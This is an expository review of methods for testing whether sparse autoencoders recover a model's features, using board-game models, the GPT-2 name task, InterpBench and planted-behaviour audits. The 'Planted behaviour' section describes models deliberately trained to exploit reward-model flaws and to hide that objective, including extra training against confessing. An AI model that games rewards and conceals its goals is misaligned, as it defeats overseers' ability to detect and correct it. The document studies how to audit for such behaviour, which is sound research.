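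Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. For *coverage*, they found the single latent that best detects each property, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged the F1 scores across properties. For *board reconstruction*, they collected all latents that are at least 95% precise for a property, then predicted the property whenever any of them fired.

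For chess, the best coverage was 0.48 and the best board reconstruction 0.85. On a model with random weights, the best scores were 0.11 and 0.01. Linear probes on the trained model reached 0.98 on both. So the autoencoders found structure that the model had learned, but not all of the structure that was there. (A more detailed table in the same paper lists lower scores for the autoencoders, 0.41 and 0.67.)

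One would expect this gap between the two scores if latents split features. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and at no other time. Each has a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40, so coverage is 0.40, while board reconstruction is perfect. Karvonen and colleagues did find many latents for combinations of pieces, such as a pawn on e4 together with a knight on f3. Such a dictionary is nearly as good as one with a latent for every piece and square for someone who wants to know the position, but much worse for someone who inspects one latent at a time.

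The results also vary widely between properties:

| Property | Probe, trained model | Best latent, trained model | Best latent, random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

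The result for en passant, a special pawn capture that is legal only right after certain moves, is convincing evidence of recovery. The result for the queen is not, because most players still have one early in the game and a random model can pick up roughly how far the game has gone. The score for giving check isn't convincing either, because a latent that fired on every position would reach 0.52 if the player could give check in 35% of them. Even the probe does badly on forks, so the autoencoder may have missed them because the model barely represents them.

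Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem with pieces on their starting squares. An autoencoder on the chess model's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on board reconstruction with these pieces included and 0.01 with them excluded. Most tests on language models have no equivalent control, because nobody can list everything that is predictable from the surface of a text.

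Researchers can also know the state of a game without knowing which features a model uses to represent it. In an Othello-playing model, linear probes for whether a disc was black or white failed, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move worked. An autoencoder scored against disc colour, the obvious choice, would have looked like a failure even if it had found the model's features perfectly.

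### How closely board games resemble language

In Othello, each of the 64 squares is always empty, the player's or the opponent's, so a third of the 192 possible properties are true at any time. A model with 512 dimensions could give all 192 perpendicular directions, so it would not need superposition to represent the board. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports far denser features in an Othello model than in language models. That model had 128 dimensions, and in its late layers the number of features active at once (L0) was close to 128. None of the recovery theorems covers such dense codes.

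Chess is a better match because its 768 combinations of piece and square outnumber the model's 512 dimensions, and at most 32 are true at once. By the rule of thumb for basis pursuit, about 120 dimensions would be enough to recover which combinations are true if their directions were random. A shortage of dimensions is therefore unlikely to explain poor coverage in chess, and the high probe scores support this.

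In a newer comparison, Cao and colleagues collected eight types of autoencoder for a single Othello model, each with 8,192 latents and an L0 between 184 and 260. Board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The types also differed in how their activations had been scaled for training, so the range isn't purely an effect of architecture. Still, the claim that autoencoders recover the board holds for only some types, even at almost the same sparsity.

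Cao and colleagues also looked for illegal moves, which are not on the usual list of board properties. Without using any labels, they measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. This measure ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. The figure rose to about 75% when they used the latents of a gated autoencoder instead. Several other types of autoencoder, but not all, also improved on the raw activations.

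### A language task with known variables

Board games differ from language, and the concepts people use to describe a board may not be the ones a model computes with. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a task that other researchers had already analyzed in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had traced this prediction to a group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. These heads use three variables: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which comes first.

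With the variables known, no unsupervised method is needed to find their directions. To get a direction for "Mary is the name that appears once", Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations over all prompts where this is true and subtracted the average over all prompts. They then rebuilt each activation as

a ≈ average activation + u(single name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

Replacing the real activations with these sums of fixed directions left the model able to do the task, and removing the sums took away much of that ability. Changing "Mary" to "Anna" in the model's representation required only subtracting one vector and adding another. So for this task, activations are close to such sums, and the model uses the directions in them. This is direct evidence for the linear picture in a language model, though only for a few variables in sentences built from templates.

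The supervised dictionary gives a standard for autoencoders. To change a name in the activation, Makelov and colleagues let each autoencoder remove or add at most two latents, which did not have to match the supervised directions. They then checked whether the model predicted the same word as it would with the activation from a prompt that contained the new name. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an autoencoder with one latent for every combination of names and order could pass this test by replacing everything at once, without having separated any of the features.

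Standard autoencoders with an L1 penalty did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, while gated and especially TopK autoencoders were competitive. But these had trained only on prompts for this task, and the TopK ones had an L0 of 3, the number of variables. These conditions are nearly as favourable as those in a synthetic experiment with the right settings. Standard autoencoders trained on ordinary web text, the usual practice, did even worse than those trained on the task.

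An autoencoder with a frozen random decoder also did significantly worse on these edits. Shi and colleagues contrast this with the editing scores of Korznikov and colleagues, where a constrained autoencoder matched a trained one. The results don't really conflict, because that constrained autoencoder was the soft-frozen version. Korznikov and colleagues' fully frozen decoder also did much worse on Gemma's layer 12, at 0.55 against 0.72. Makelov and colleagues' task is probably harder for random directions, because two random directions can rarely add up to a precise change, whereas Korznikov and colleagues trained a mask that could exchange many latents together.

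### Planted circuits

The circuit in the name task was itself found through interpretability research, so it could be incomplete. Researchers can also train a network to contain a circuit they chose, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues did with the small transformers in *InterpBench* (2024). They start from an algorithm with named variables and assign each variable to a component of the network, such as an attention head. They then copy a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and train the network to give the answer the algorithm would give if the corresponding variable were copied in the same way. Training also penalises any effect on the output from components outside the circuit.

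InterpBench includes a version of the name task and many simpler algorithms. Its main use is to test methods that search for circuits, but researchers could also use its networks to check whether a latent follows a variable that the output is known to depend on. They would still not know the direction of each variable, because the training fixes which component carries the variable but not how the component encodes it. The activations are also less natural than they seem, because ordinary training doesn't require each variable to stay in its own component. Features in these networks may therefore be tidier than in a language model.

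### Planted behaviour

Researchers can apply the same idea to a full-sized language model by planting a behaviour instead of a circuit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents, and it did not readily reveal its objective. Four teams then tried to find the objective without being told what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

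The successful teams used sparse autoencoders along with unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The game therefore shows that autoencoders can help in an investigation, but it gives little evidence about whether they recovered a feature. A latent that fires on text about reward models could help an investigator find the model's objective even if the model never used that latent's direction in pursuing it. A failed investigation would be just as hard to interpret, since the investigators might have overlooked, among thousands of latents, one that had recovered the feature.

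A single model also can't show how much the result depends on how researchers planted the behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Behaviours that models had learned from invented documents were easier to discover than those learned from examples of the behaviour, and extra training against confessing made discovery harder. The result therefore depends on the planting method, as it does with synthetic generators, and nobody knows which method produces behaviours most like those that arise by accident.

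### Which part of the argument each test supports

The argument from planted features needs a method that recovers them (premise 1) and language model activations that resemble the artificial ones (premise 2). The tests in this table bear on different parts of it:

| Test | What researchers know | Activations | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders with random parts | which parts could not learn | from a real language model | whether good scores on a language model can support the conclusion without the premises |
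| Transformers with random weights | that the network learned little or nothing | real text, random computation | the same |
| Board games | the state of the game | from a network trained on one game | premise 1, extended to features that a network learned by itself |
| Name task | three variables and the circuit that uses them | from a real language model, on template sentences | premise 2 for one task, and whether latents control what the model uses |
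| InterpBench | the variable each component carries | from small networks with unusual training | whether a method finds variables that the network uses |
| Planted behaviour | what the model does | from a language model after extra training | whether the method helps investigators |

None of these controls and models supplies the true feature directions, so none can replace the cosine scores computed on synthetic data. As the activations become more realistic, researchers know less about them, and in the most realistic case they know only what the model does.

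Premise 2 would be better supported if the autoencoders that do best on planted features also did best in these other settings. There is some evidence of this for Matryoshka autoencoders. They had the most accurate directions and highest F1 on SynthSAEBench-16k and, according to Shi and colleagues, lead on five of the eight scores in SAEBench, a standard set of tests on language models. But those scores include interpretability and sparse probing, which fall only slightly when parts of an autoencoder are random. Board games would be a stronger check, but only two of the eight autoencoder types that Cao and colleagues compared, L1 and BatchTopK, were among the five in the original SynthSAEBench study.
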